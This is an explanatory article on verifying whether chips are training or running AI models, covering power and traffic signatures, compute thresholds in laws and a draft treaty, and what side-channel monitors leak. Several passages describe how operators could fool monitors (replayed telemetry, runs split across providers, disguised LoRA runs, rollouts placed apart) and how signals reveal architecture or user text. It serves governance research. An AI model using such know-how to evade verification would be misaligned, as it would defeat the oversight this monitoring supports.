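# Telling AI training from inference on chips without invasive monitoring

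## What chips do in training and inference, and who wants to tell them apart

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training is computation that changes the weights. In inference, the everyday use of the model, the weights stay fixed and the chips compute outputs, such as the next words of a reply. The same chips can do both, often in the same building, and much of the arithmetic is identical.

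Some proposed rules would ban large training runs, or make developers report them, but leave inference unrestricted. Enforcing such a rule requires finding out whether a set of chips is doing training or inference. Researchers call the party that runs the chips the operator (sometimes the "prover") and the outside party that checks it the verifier. Operators guard their models, their data and their customers' queries, so researchers have looked for differences in how training and inference use the hardware that a verifier can detect without seeing any of this information.

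### The hardware

Most large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once. NVIDIA's H100 is a common yardstick. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the unit of computing capacity in a draft treaty, and lists its speed as 989 trillion floating-point operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, which holds the numbers the chip is working on.

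A server is a box that typically holds eight such GPUs. Fast links join the GPUs inside a server, and a slower network joins the servers. Together, these links make up the interconnect, which models need because they are too large for a single chip. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so even inference has to spread it over at least two H100s.

### One training step

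Training repeats a single step many thousands of times. The operator cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gathers a few million of them into a batch, and splits the batch among groups of GPUs. The rest of the step has four parts.

1. In the forward pass, the chips run the tokens through the model layer by layer and compute a prediction for each next token. Comparing predictions with the real text gives an error.
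2. In the backward pass, they work back through the layers from that error and compute, for every weight, how a small change in it would raise or lower the error. This set of numbers is the gradient.
3. Each group of GPUs now has a gradient based only on its own share of the text, so the groups exchange gradients over the interconnect and average them.
4. In the optimizer update, the chips use the averaged gradient to move every weight slightly.

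During training, no chip can begin the next step until all of them have finished the current one, so one slow GPU slows the whole run. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026), a study of how these facilities load the electricity grid, attributes their unusual power draw to this synchronisation. Engineers reduce the waiting by starting to exchange some gradients during the backward pass, but the chips must still synchronise at the end of each step.

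### One inference request

A request to a chatbot has two phases. In prefill, the chips read the whole prompt at once, which keeps their arithmetic units busy, and store intermediate results for later use. In decode, they produce the reply one token at a time. Each new token needs another forward pass, for which the chips must fetch the weights from memory again, so memory speed usually limits how fast they can decode. Operators avoid some of this repeated fetching by decoding many customers' replies together.

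Inference has no backward pass, no gradient and no optimizer update. When the reply is done, the weights are what they were before.

### Counting the operations

The usual estimate of how much computation a language model needs counts only multiplications by matrices of weights, which make up almost all the work. Take one such matrix, W, with n weights, and one token, represented as a list of numbers x. The forward pass computes y = xWᵀ, which uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 2n operations. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth observation, gives the rest of the derivation. The backward pass computes how the error depends on x, which the layer below needs for its own backward pass, and how the error depends on W, which is the gradient for the weights. Each is a multiplication of the same size and takes another 2n operations. Training therefore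 takes 6n operations per token, compared with 2n for inference.

| Computation | Operations per weight, per token | For a 70-billion-parameter model, per token |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 2 | 1.4 × 10^11 |
| Backward pass | 4 | 2.8 × 10^11 |
| Training (both passes) | 6 | 4.2 × 10^11 |
| Inference (forward pass only) | 2 | 1.4 × 10^11 |

The estimate has been in use since at least 2020, when *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, multiplied the operations in a forward pass by three to get the total for training. The estimate leaves out some operations, mainly those in attention, which relates each token to earlier ones and takes more computation as the text gets longer. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) made a fuller count for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and got 5.03 × 10^11 operations per training token, 1.20 times the simple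 estimate. That count also assumes that a backward pass takes twice as many operations as a forward pass throughout, so training still takes three times as many operations per token as inference.

The choice of inference phase also makes little difference. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that the operations per token outside attention are the same for a training forward pass, prefill and decode.

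The 70-billion-parameter model performs about 2.1 × 10^14 operations to process a 1,000-token prompt and generate a 500-token reply, which would take one H100 a fifth of a second at its rated speed. A training step on a batch of four million tokens takes about 1.7 × 10^18 operations, or 8,000 times as many. On 1,024 H100s running at a third of their rated speed, that step takes about five seconds.

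A verifier cannot tell training from inference just by counting operations. Training takes three times as much arithmetic per token, but a verifier who sees only the chips does not know how many tokens they processed. An inference service that handles three times as many tokens as a training run does the same amount of arithmetic. A useful sign has to come from the order and arrangement of the work.

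### What differs physically

During training, power draw is high while the chips compute and falls while they exchange gradients, and this cycle repeats at every step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the length of a step as T = 1/(f(1 + ξ)), where f is the baseline frequency and ξ is a small random variation that differs at each step. The baseline frequency is fixed within a run but varies between runs with model size, batch size, hardware and how the operator divides the work. A verifier therefore has to look for any steady frequency rather than one known in advance. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites profiling studies in which the compute-heavy part takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle.

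*EasyRider* (2026), which proposes hardware to smooth out power swings, reports that large training clusters may drop 80% to 95% of their load within a fraction of a second, every few seconds. An ordinary cloud data centre runs millions of small jobs that start at different moments, so its total power draw changes gradually over minutes or hours. Inference for the public should look more like this gradual pattern, since customers send their requests independently.

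Training also moves far more data between servers than inference does. If every gradient takes two bytes, each full copy of the 70-billion-parameter model produces 140 gigabytes of gradients per step, and the copies have to combine them before the next step. In inference, a customer's prompt and the reply come to a few kilobytes. A model split over several GPUs also passes intermediate results between them during inference, but that traffic can mostly stay within one server. Scher and colleagues write that, with the algorithms of 2025, training needs so much more bandwidth than inference that slow cables between chips would prevent training while still allowing inference.

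The least obvious difference is the optimizer update, which involves very little arithmetic. In the example above, the forward and backward passes perform about 24 million operations per weight in each step (six for each of four million tokens), while the update needs perhaps a dozen. But the update must read and rewrite every weight, along with the running averages that most optimizers keep for each one. The arithmetic units sit mostly idle while data moves in and out of memory, and the power draw dips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the current flowing into a single GPU and found that this phase did the most to make training recognisable. A chip waiting on memory isn't necessarily training, since memory speed also limits decode, but inference lacks the short, regular interruption that follows each long stretch of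 heavy arithmetic in training.

### Who would ask

A cloud provider might want to know whether a customer is training a model or running inference. Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud providers, and Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that these providers should act as intermediaries for regulators, much as banks do for the authorities that police money laundering. They expect frontier training to show up in a provider's ordinary records as tens of thousands of chips in near-constant use, with patterned traffic between servers and little traffic outside.

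A regulator with a compute threshold for training might also want to tell training from inference. The best-known example of such a threshold is in US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences (Federal Register, 2023). Owners of clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s in one data centre, also had to report. The order also called for rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

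Training a 70-billion-parameter model on about 240 trillion tokens takes 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues estimate that this would require around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed. Their figure looks high, since the same assumptions yield about 38,000 with the peak of 989 trillion operations per second given above, but either number would be a huge installation. The same model would also perform 10^26 operations by processing 710 trillion tokens during inference, but the order's threshold for models did not count inference operations.

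President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) records. California, New York and Illinois all use the same threshold, defining a frontier model by training compute above 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Federal policy has moved away from compute. Executive Order 14409 of 2026 selects models by their cyber capabilities, using a classified benchmark, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains.

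Telling training from inference is hardest when a state wants to check a rival. Governments may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, since restraint on one side alone could leave that side weaker. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for verification on this point. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the division of computing power between training and inference among the things that outsiders can verify now or soon, but it is much less optimistic about verification between rivals. Expert estimates for hardware that would work for two rival states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

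### An agreement that depends on the distinction

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants superintelligent AI halted, drafted a treaty that depends more on telling training from inference than any of the laws above do. Missing a training run under a reporting law means losing a report, but under this treaty the missed run could be what the treaty is meant to stop.

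A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. For models that existed before the agreement, the coalition would cap further training at 10^23 operations. These limits are low, given that DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. A 70-billion-parameter model would reach the 10^24 limit after training on 2.4 trillion tokens.

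Under the draft, people could go on using existing models, so monitoring "starts with discerning" whether chips are doing inference or training. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to sit in a declared facility under continuous verification. (Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.) Possible verification methods include inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, mechanisms on the chips and repeat runs of declared work. If none of them gives enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, which would shut down lawful services even when everybody is honest.

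The draft defines a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters. This includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, even though much of the computing in reinforcement learning is itself inference. The design depends on inference on existing models being fairly harmless. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. They accept that for models capable of automating much of AI development, controls would have to cover inference too and would be more invasive.

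### Tenants and owners

How far a verifier can trust any of these signs depends on what the operator controls. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) distinguishes two cases.

A cloud tenant rents GPU time and controls the programs it runs, but not the machine's underlying operating system, hypervisor (the software that divides a machine among customers) or hardware. The provider can read the chips' reports of power, temperature and memory use from a level the tenant cannot reach. The tenant can still change how its programs behave, or split a training run among several providers so that each sees only part of it. Catching a split run depends on every provider recognising training on its own machines.

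An owner of the machines controls all the software and decides what runs when, so the chip's readings reach the verifier through the party under suspicion. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that such an operator could invent readings, or replay old ones from permitted work while running something else, and that no improvement in the detector would help. Rahman and Tajdari argue that the same physics applies to tenants and owners, since a backward pass takes twice the computation of a forward pass whoever owns the chip. They are right, but this helps only if the verifier's readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari's own results for owners assume hardware that stops the operator from switching off or altering the counters and from feeding false readings to the monitor.

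A probe that belongs to the verifier and sits outside the chip avoids the owner's software but requires physical access to the building. When the owner is a rival state, the UN board also worries that someone could build a backdoor into the chips or tamper with them in transit.

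## What counts as training

Laws, treaties and experiments draw the line between training and inference in different places: by mechanism, by purpose or by scale.

Training can be defined by its mechanism, as any computation that changes a model's weights. Scher and colleagues define it this way in their draft treaty, and an engineer can apply the definition to a recording of a chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, cut such recordings into five-second windows and counted a window as training if it held at least one complete optimizer step. Five-second windows suit a small model like Kimpson's, which had 168 million weights, but a step on a frontier model can last longer than that and would need longer windows.

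A definition of training by purpose covers any computing used to make a model more capable. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act takes this approach, counting computation in activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Its examples are pre-training (the first and usually longest stage, on a large body of text), fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and synthetic data generation, which involves running inference on a model to produce the data.

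A definition by scale covers only computing above a threshold, such as the AI Act's 10^25 operations. It needs another definition to specify which operations to count. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the Act use both of the other definitions for this. For an ordinary general-purpose model, developers count the operations that contribute directly to updating weights. To check whether a model has crossed the 10^25 threshold, they count all computing that contributed or will contribute to its capabilities. Their estimate may be off by up to 30%.

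*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposed a narrower test. A computation counts if it either directly updates the final model's weights or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state.

### Hard cases

| Case | Do the weights change? | Is the aim a more capable model? | Does it count toward the EU's 10^25? |
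|---|---|---|---|
| Generating text for reinforcement learning | Not while the text is being written | Yes | Yes |
| Low-rank adaptation | Only the added ones | Yes | Yes |
| Learning during deployment | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Generating synthetic data or distillation outputs | No | Yes | Yes, unless the data are public |
| Research experiments | Yes | Only indirectly | No |
| Evaluations inside a training job | No | No | No |
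| Updates computed and then discarded | Not lastingly | No | Probably not |

In reinforcement learning (RL), a language model writes several answers (rollouts) to each problem, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The model's weights stay fixed while it writes the rollouts, so the chips are running inference, even though the rollouts are used only for training. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning would leave out more than 99% of the work. They count the search as training too, because the positions it produced depended on the network's state at that moment and would have been much less useful for training another network.

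Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights. This reduces the arithmetic by only about a third, because a frozen weight skips only the calculation of its own gradient and so needs four operations per token instead of six. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) assumes an even smaller reduction, with a LoRA update using a + (1 − a)f times the compute of a full update, where f is the share of weights in training and a is 0.85. With f at 1%, a LoRA update uses about 85% as much compute as a full one.

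LoRA nearly eliminates the exchange of gradients and the optimizer update, since both involve only the added weights. Those are two of the best physical signs of training, and detectors do worse on some disguised LoRA runs. Small modifications are also lightly regulated. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

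**Learning during deployment.** An operator could keep updating a model while customers use it. Mechanically this is training, but recital 111 counts compute only up to deployment. However, *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its development and use. This suggests that the count should continue after deployment. Small updates might take months to add up to a threshold. A system can also improve with its weights fixed, by saving notes and reading them back, and this remains inference however much the system improves.

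**Synthetic data and distillation.** Developers often train one model on the output of another. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher", and the chips running the teacher do only inference. The European Commission counts the forward passes that generate private training data as training, even if the developer rejects the data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. The Commission excludes the computing that trained the teacher. It also excludes the generation of data that anyone can obtain, so publishing a dataset can change whether the computation that produced it counts, even after that computation has finished. Erben and colleagues would exclude most synthetic data because developers can reuse it for other models, though they concede that recital 111 lists it.

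**Research experiments.** Laboratories train many models they never release. These runs look like any other training to a monitor, but the EU's count excludes them if they improve the final model only through what people learned from them. This exclusion could be large. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* supports this, though the rest of the spending need not all be on experiments. Under the draft treaty, an experiment above 10^22 operations would need approval like any other run.

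Developers test a model repeatedly as it trains. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a technical report on an open reasoning model, describes a system that mixes test questions with training questions and sends both to the same chips. The EU counts the answers to the training questions as training but leaves out the test answers, so when two requests reach one chip within the same second, one can count as training and the other not.

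An operator might compute complete updates and discard them, for instance to test new hardware. The chips do everything that training involves, but no changed model remains. Kimpson's detector flagged these runs just as it flagged real training. Weights can also change with little or no training. *Thomson* (2026) describes changing the values that an open-weight model expressed, partly by editing its weights directly, and later merging models by combining their weights. Merging creates a new model without any backward pass, so the Commission counts the computing that trained the original models.

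### A reinforcement-learning run, chip by chip

RL causes the most trouble in practice because so much of the work is generation. For its RL stage, *INTELLECT-3* used 60 servers with eight H200s each, 16 to update the weights and 44 to generate answers. (The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100 and more memory.) Each step used 16 answers to each of 256 problems and took about 1,500 seconds. An error-free monitor on every chip would report the following.

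| Chips | Share of the total | What they do | Monitor's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 27% | Forward passes, backward passes, optimizer updates | Training |
| 352 | 73% | Prefill and decode | Inference |

All 480 chips would be working on the same training run. Every report would be correct, but a verifier who added them up would conclude that the operator was using about a quarter of its chips for training.

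If the 352 generating chips were in a separate building, a verifier there would see only what looked like an inference service. Developers already separate generating answers from updating the weights for ordinary engineering reasons. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), an earlier project, contributors' machines in many places generated the answers without communicating with one another, and sending them a new 62-gigabyte copy of the weights took 14 minutes on average. *RollArt* (2025) runs the two jobs on separate clusters, using chips with fast arithmetic for updating and chips with fast memory for decoding.

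In other systems, the same chips alternate between the two activities, so each monitor would report both. At the timings in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a chip working on the larger of the paper's two models would generate text for about 770 seconds, spend roughly two minutes on the rest of the step, then repeat. A verifier who sampled the chip for a few seconds would probably find it generating text.

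The share of time that goes to generation depends mostly on how long the answers are. Buyya (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cites measurements of about 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90% of each step. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes a 413-second step in which the update took about 10 seconds. But *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that updating usually takes about as long as generation, and *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which trained a model to operate computers, divided its 512 H200s evenly between the two. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, the larger model spent 23% of the time on generation and 41% on updating in the first stage, but generation rose to 87% in a later stage with longer answers.

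Generation can account for a much smaller share of a training run's operations than of its time or chips. For each token, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate it, one to run a reference copy of the model over it, and the standard number of training operations for the update. A forward pass takes two operations per weight and training takes six, so the total is ten, of which generation accounts for 20%. Generation takes a much larger share of the time because decode leaves the arithmetic units waiting for memory.

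Discarded answers raise generation's share of operations because they require generation but no update. *INTELLECT-2* reports about 4.5 times as many operations for generation as for updating. By the simple count, this would require 13 or 14 generated tokens for every token used in an update. The project discarded all the answers to a problem when they earned the same score, but the ratio is so high that it may reflect the capacity of the chips rather than the operations they performed.

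Generating chips do differ from a public chatbot service in that they keep receiving new weights. *Qwen-CUA* made 1,000 updates in about five days, or one every seven minutes, while a public service might keep the same weights for weeks. The software in *Miles v0.1* (2026) stops its generating chips only to install new weights, but such interruptions can be very short. *What Broke & Why* measured 0.019 seconds to transfer 27 gigabytes over fast links. A verifier looking for this sign would do better to watch the traffic between groups of chips than the arithmetic on any one chip.

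### Four questions for a verifier

Discussions of verification often run together four questions that can have different answers for the same set of chips.

*Is this chip training?* This concerns one chip during one period, and for most of the chips in *INTELLECT-3* the correct answer is no.

*Is the chip doing only declared work?* Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work, so an alarm means only that the chip did something else. That could be an undeclared weather simulation rather than training, and a training run could itself be declared and approved. Generation for RL might pass both a check for training and a check for undeclared work if the operator had declared a text-generation service using the same model.

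A verifier can estimate how many operations ran by multiplying the number of chips, the time, the chips' rated speed and their utilisation (the fraction of that speed they achieve). *Qwen-CUA* used about 61,440 H200-hours. Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 5% to 20% for RL, which gives between 1.1 × 10^22 and 4.4 × 10^22 operations. If the verifier counted only the half of the chips that did the updating, at the same utilisation, the range would be 0.5 × 10^22 to 2.2 × 10^22. The draft treaty requires approval above 10^22, so whether this run needs approval could depend on whether generation counts. Erben and colleagues point out that a total based on hardware includes everything the chips did and cannot be broken down by what each operation was for.

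Physical monitors cannot determine whether anyone has produced a large new model, which is the question behind most of the proposed rules. They detect a pattern of computation that is the same whether the operator keeps the new weights, deletes them or never applies the updates. The pattern also reveals little about what the resulting model can do. To show that training produced a more capable model, a verifier needs other evidence, such as records, stored weights or tests of the model.

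### Is the distinction losing its importance?

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that rules about training compute miss a growing part of what makes AI systems capable. This argument can be extended to verification.

1. Rules single out training because the computing that went into a model used to be the main determinant of what it could do.
2. Developers now get more capability from inference. A model can try a problem many times, reason for longer, or work inside software that gives it tools and memory. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations when the model answers in one pass may require only 10^24 if the model makes many attempts.
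3. Within training, developers have been putting more computing into RL, where much of the work is generation. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came from RL and other training after pre-training.
4. A chip that generates text for RL does much the same work as a chip that serves customers.

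If this is right, a verifier could tell training from inference perfectly and still miss much of what rules on training are meant to control. Even Erben and colleagues, who favour compute thresholds, think the boundary between training and deployment is disappearing.

The second premise is right about the direction, but Ansari's factor of 100 is an illustration, not a measurement. Ansari also says the AI Act's threshold does not address inference. This is fair for inference after release, but the Commission does count private data generation during development. On the third premise, SemiAnalysis adds that OpenAI has since fixed its pre-training problems, so those 18 months may have been a pause.

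Defenders of the distinction can reply that a developer still has to update the weights to train a model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already do, but notes that RL makes possible some tasks that no amount of inference would. Updating a frontier model also takes a lot of hardware, even if it is a small share of the run. A common training setup stores about 16 bytes for each weight, to hold the weight itself, its gradient and the optimizer's running averages. The 397 billion weights of *Qwen-CUA* would therefore need 6.4 terabytes, the memory of about 80 H100s, and the developers used 256 H200s for updating. Those chips run backward passes and exchange gradients. A verifier who recognised this activity would know that training was under way, even if all the chips generating outputs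 appeared to be doing ordinary inference.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, rely on the same asymmetry between training and inference. They want to limit traffic between servers to confirm that nobody is training new large models, and they see training methods that need less communication as the main threat to this approach.

The reply is convincing for a ban on new large models, particularly for pre-training, in which all the chips run backward passes. It is weaker for a rule that limits improvements to existing models. By the estimate above, the whole *Qwen-CUA* run used less than half of the 10^23 operations that the draft treaty would allow for further training of an existing model, so a verifier could detect every update and find no violation. An operator can also make an existing model more useful by running it for longer or in more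 copies. This produces no updates to detect, so only a limit on inference would apply.

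## What makes monitoring invasive

Arms-control agreements have varied widely in how intrusive their verification was. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) contrasts the "extremely intrusive" verification of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with the sensor network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which works entirely from a distance. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) looks for ways to measure such differences, for example by counting an agreement's inspection mechanisms. A count doesn't help much with chips, because a single sensor might reveal anything from almost nothing to customers' text. Monitoring can burden an operator in at least five ways, and a method that reduces one burden can still impose another.

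### The costs to an operator

Most obviously, monitoring can reveal sensitive information. A verifier might learn what customers typed, the weights (which would let anyone run the model), the architecture (how many layers a model has and how they fit together), how much business the operator does, or which chips do military work. Baker and colleagues write that verification has historically had to avoid leaks that endanger a state's security and, to a lesser extent, leaks of trade secrets. Some of the security risk comes from information about the chips rather than the models. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that a monitor who knows how many chips a state has, how it connects them and how busy they are could work out how fast that state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

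Monitoring can also slow the chips down. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of a GPU's built-in counters once a second, which has no measurable effect on the work. They contrast this with an earlier monitor built on a debugging tool, which added 1,200% to 5,300% to running time. At that rate, a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours, which no operator would accept.

Some methods require people or equipment inside the building. Gargiulo and Kulp clamp their probe around the cable that powers a single GPU, and expect that a regulator using one would probably have to monitor the site continuously. Kimpson's method requires temporary access to the operator's own chips to record what permitted work looks like. The recording takes several sessions, and someone has to make sure that the operator trains nothing in the meantime. A meter on a building's power supply requires much less access.

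An instrument might also do more than its owner admits. A coil around a power cable can't alter a computation, but someone could hide another sensor in its casing. A device that all traffic must pass through could delay or block that traffic, and a mechanism built into a chip might be able to switch the chip off. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026), China is sceptical of Western verification technology and points to a 2025 episode in which Nvidia was rebuked after US lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve the use of any verification mechanism that can also enforce the rules.

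Finally, monitoring is more invasive when it is continuous, because it builds up a history of measurements. Daley warns that a state must consider what a rival could infer from stored data with future tools as well as present ones. Most proposals still rely on continuous measurement because an inspector who visits twice a year misses whatever happens between visits.

The table lists seven sources of evidence, roughly from least to most invasive, and their grades on these measures. Hashes are short fingerprints of data that do not reveal the data.

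| Evidence | What the verifier could learn | Slowdown | Physical access | Risk of spying or sabotage | Continuous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Low: chips rented, hours, spending | None | None | Low | No |
| Facility power | Low: total activity, and so a hint of business volume | None | Low: a meter on the supply | Low | Yes |
| Chip counters | Medium: each chip's load and memory use, possibly architecture | None measurable | None for a cloud provider | Medium | Yes |
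| Traffic volume | Medium: customer demand, how the chips work together | Little or none | Medium: network equipment | Medium | Yes |
| Hashed traffic | Low, until the verifier asks for the contents | Small delay | High: a device on every outside link | High: the device could block traffic | Yes |
| Board-level current | Medium to high: architecture, at worst weights or text | None | High: a probe in each server checked | Medium: no control over the chip | Yes |
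| Full contents | High: data, weights and code | Depends on the method | High, unless the provider already has access | High | Continuous or by sample |

These grades are rough judgements, and different operators would order the rows differently. A chatbot company might care most about keeping its customers' text private and hardly mind a power meter. A military laboratory might object to the meter because surges in power use would reveal when it was busy. Billing records get the best grades, but they exist only for rented chips, not for chips an operator owns and uses itself.

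### Are physical signals "content-agnostic"?

Rahman and Tajdari call their counters "content-agnostic" and "privacy-preserving" because they measure physical effects such as power, temperature and memory use, without access to the model's weights, training data or settings. This is true of what the counters record, but someone could easily infer some things about the model and its use from the readings. Adding up the memory in use across a group of chips gives an upper limit on the model's size, though the actual size can be well below it because software that serves models often reserves spare memory. The utilisation readings also rise and fall with the number of customers using a service at different times of day.

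*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) tested how much more can be inferred in this way. In its scenario, several customers share a cloud GPU, and one tries to learn about another's model. That customer has no special privileges and can read only the chip's power and temperature, about seven times a second. The researchers ran eight published language models and eight vision models, recorded 100 two-minute traces of each, and trained a classifier on 80% of the traces. On the rest, the classifier identified the correct model family 95% of the time for language models and 91% for vision models. It also inferred the number of layers and of attention heads (parallel units within each layer), with a reported accuracy of 100%.

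The experiment's task was easier than a real spy's. The classifier chose from a short list of known models, and the language models had at most about three billion weights. The researchers also let the chip cool to the same temperature before each recording. An unreleased model spread over thousands of chips would be much harder to identify. Still, power and temperature are two of the nine counters that Rahman and Tajdari use, so the claim that such readings reveal nothing about a model's settings is too strong. They take one reading per second, compared with seven in *Energon*. The slower rate may help, but it does not by itself prove that the architecture is safe.

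When Chaudhuri and colleagues told NVIDIA what they had found, the company replied that customers should disable telemetry for more security-sensitive uses. That advice is awkward for verification, because a verifier who depends on chip counters needs the operator to leave them on.

Researchers have recovered more from signals outside the chip. In 2022 Maia and colleagues showed that the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable reveals the structure of the neural network the chip is running. Gargiulo and Kulp's own probe measures the same kind of signal. They also cite 2026 work in which Horváth and colleagues used electromagnetic emissions to try to recover the weights themselves. Both experiments set out to extract secrets with equipment chosen for the purpose, so they show what a dishonest inspector might attempt with a good enough probe rather than what a training detector reveals in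 normal use.

### User text from expert routing

What customers write is the most sensitive information a side channel could reveal. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) studies this risk for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. Each layer of such a model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and saves computation by sending each token through only a few of them. The choice of experts depends on the token and the text around it.

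The model they tested, gpt-oss-20b, has 24 of these layers and uses 4 of 32 experts in each. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts out of 32, so the choice in one layer can carry at most

log₂(35,960) ≈ 15.1 bits,

and the choices in all 24 layers at most 363 bits. Picking one token out of the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes no more than 17.6 bits. The limit of 363 bits is very loose, because choices in different layers overlap and also depend on context. By measuring how often each combination occurred, Nuriyev and Kulp lowered the limit to 206 bits. That still leaves plenty of room for the choices to identify the text.

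To test this, they ran 100 million tokens of web text through the model, recorded which experts it used, and trained a second network to reconstruct the text from those records. On 10 million unseen tokens, in passages of 32 tokens, the second network recovered 91.2% of tokens exactly. A simpler version that looked at each token in isolation recovered 63.1%. Replacing some recorded choices with random ones, to imitate measurement error, lowered the accuracy but did not eliminate the leak.

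Nuriyev and Kulp's experiment began with a perfect record of the experts in all 24 layers. They did not obtain that record from current, power or radio emissions, though they note that Ding and colleagues (2025) had inferred experts from performance counters inside the GPU. It remains to be shown whether a current probe could do the same.

Inferring which experts a model chose looks close to impossible from slow readings. A chip generating 100 tokens a second for one customer makes 2,400 choices of experts each second, and a monitor that takes one reading per second gets a single average over all of them. Decoding many customers' replies together mixes the signal further. The averaging does not protect against a probe that samples millions of times a second. Nuriyev and Kulp also describe a case in which high speed might matter less. If the operator places different experts on different chips,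 knowing which chips are active at each moment could be enough to infer the experts, so probes on many chips could reveal more than one probe on the whole building.

Nobody seems to have measured what a training detector's own readings leak. Rahman and Tajdari argue that their method preserves privacy because of the kind of data it collects. Gargiulo and Kulp list attacks that used related signals, but they and Kimpson evaluate only how well their detectors recognise workloads. Gargiulo and Kulp have published 1,610 recordings covering 17 language models, so a researcher could test for leakage fairly easily by training a classifier to name the model instead of the activity. Daley also refers to recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, though none of this shows that a whole monitoring system would withstand a hostile state.

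### How to reveal less

The simplest remedy is to measure less. INF inspectors needed to identify a missile's type, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how experts built a radiation detector that could do this from the pattern of neutrons, with little disruption to the site. A chip monitor can likewise sample less often. Gargiulo and Kulp lost little accuracy when they kept only one in every 256 samples.

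Slower sampling protects some secrets much better than others. Text changes with every token, so averaging readings over a second destroys most of the evidence of it. A model's architecture and the site's daily pattern of customer demand stay the same for weeks, so a verifier can work them out by collecting slow readings for long enough.

Another remedy is to process the measurements on site and send out only the result. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe takes about 50 million samples in five seconds. Their classifier reduces these to 30 numbers, such as the share of the signal in each frequency band, and uses them to label the work as training, inference or unrelated to AI. None of the numbers depends on the absolute strength of the current. If a sealed box in the data centre did the calculation and then erased the samples, the verifier would never hold the samples, from which someone might extract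 a model.

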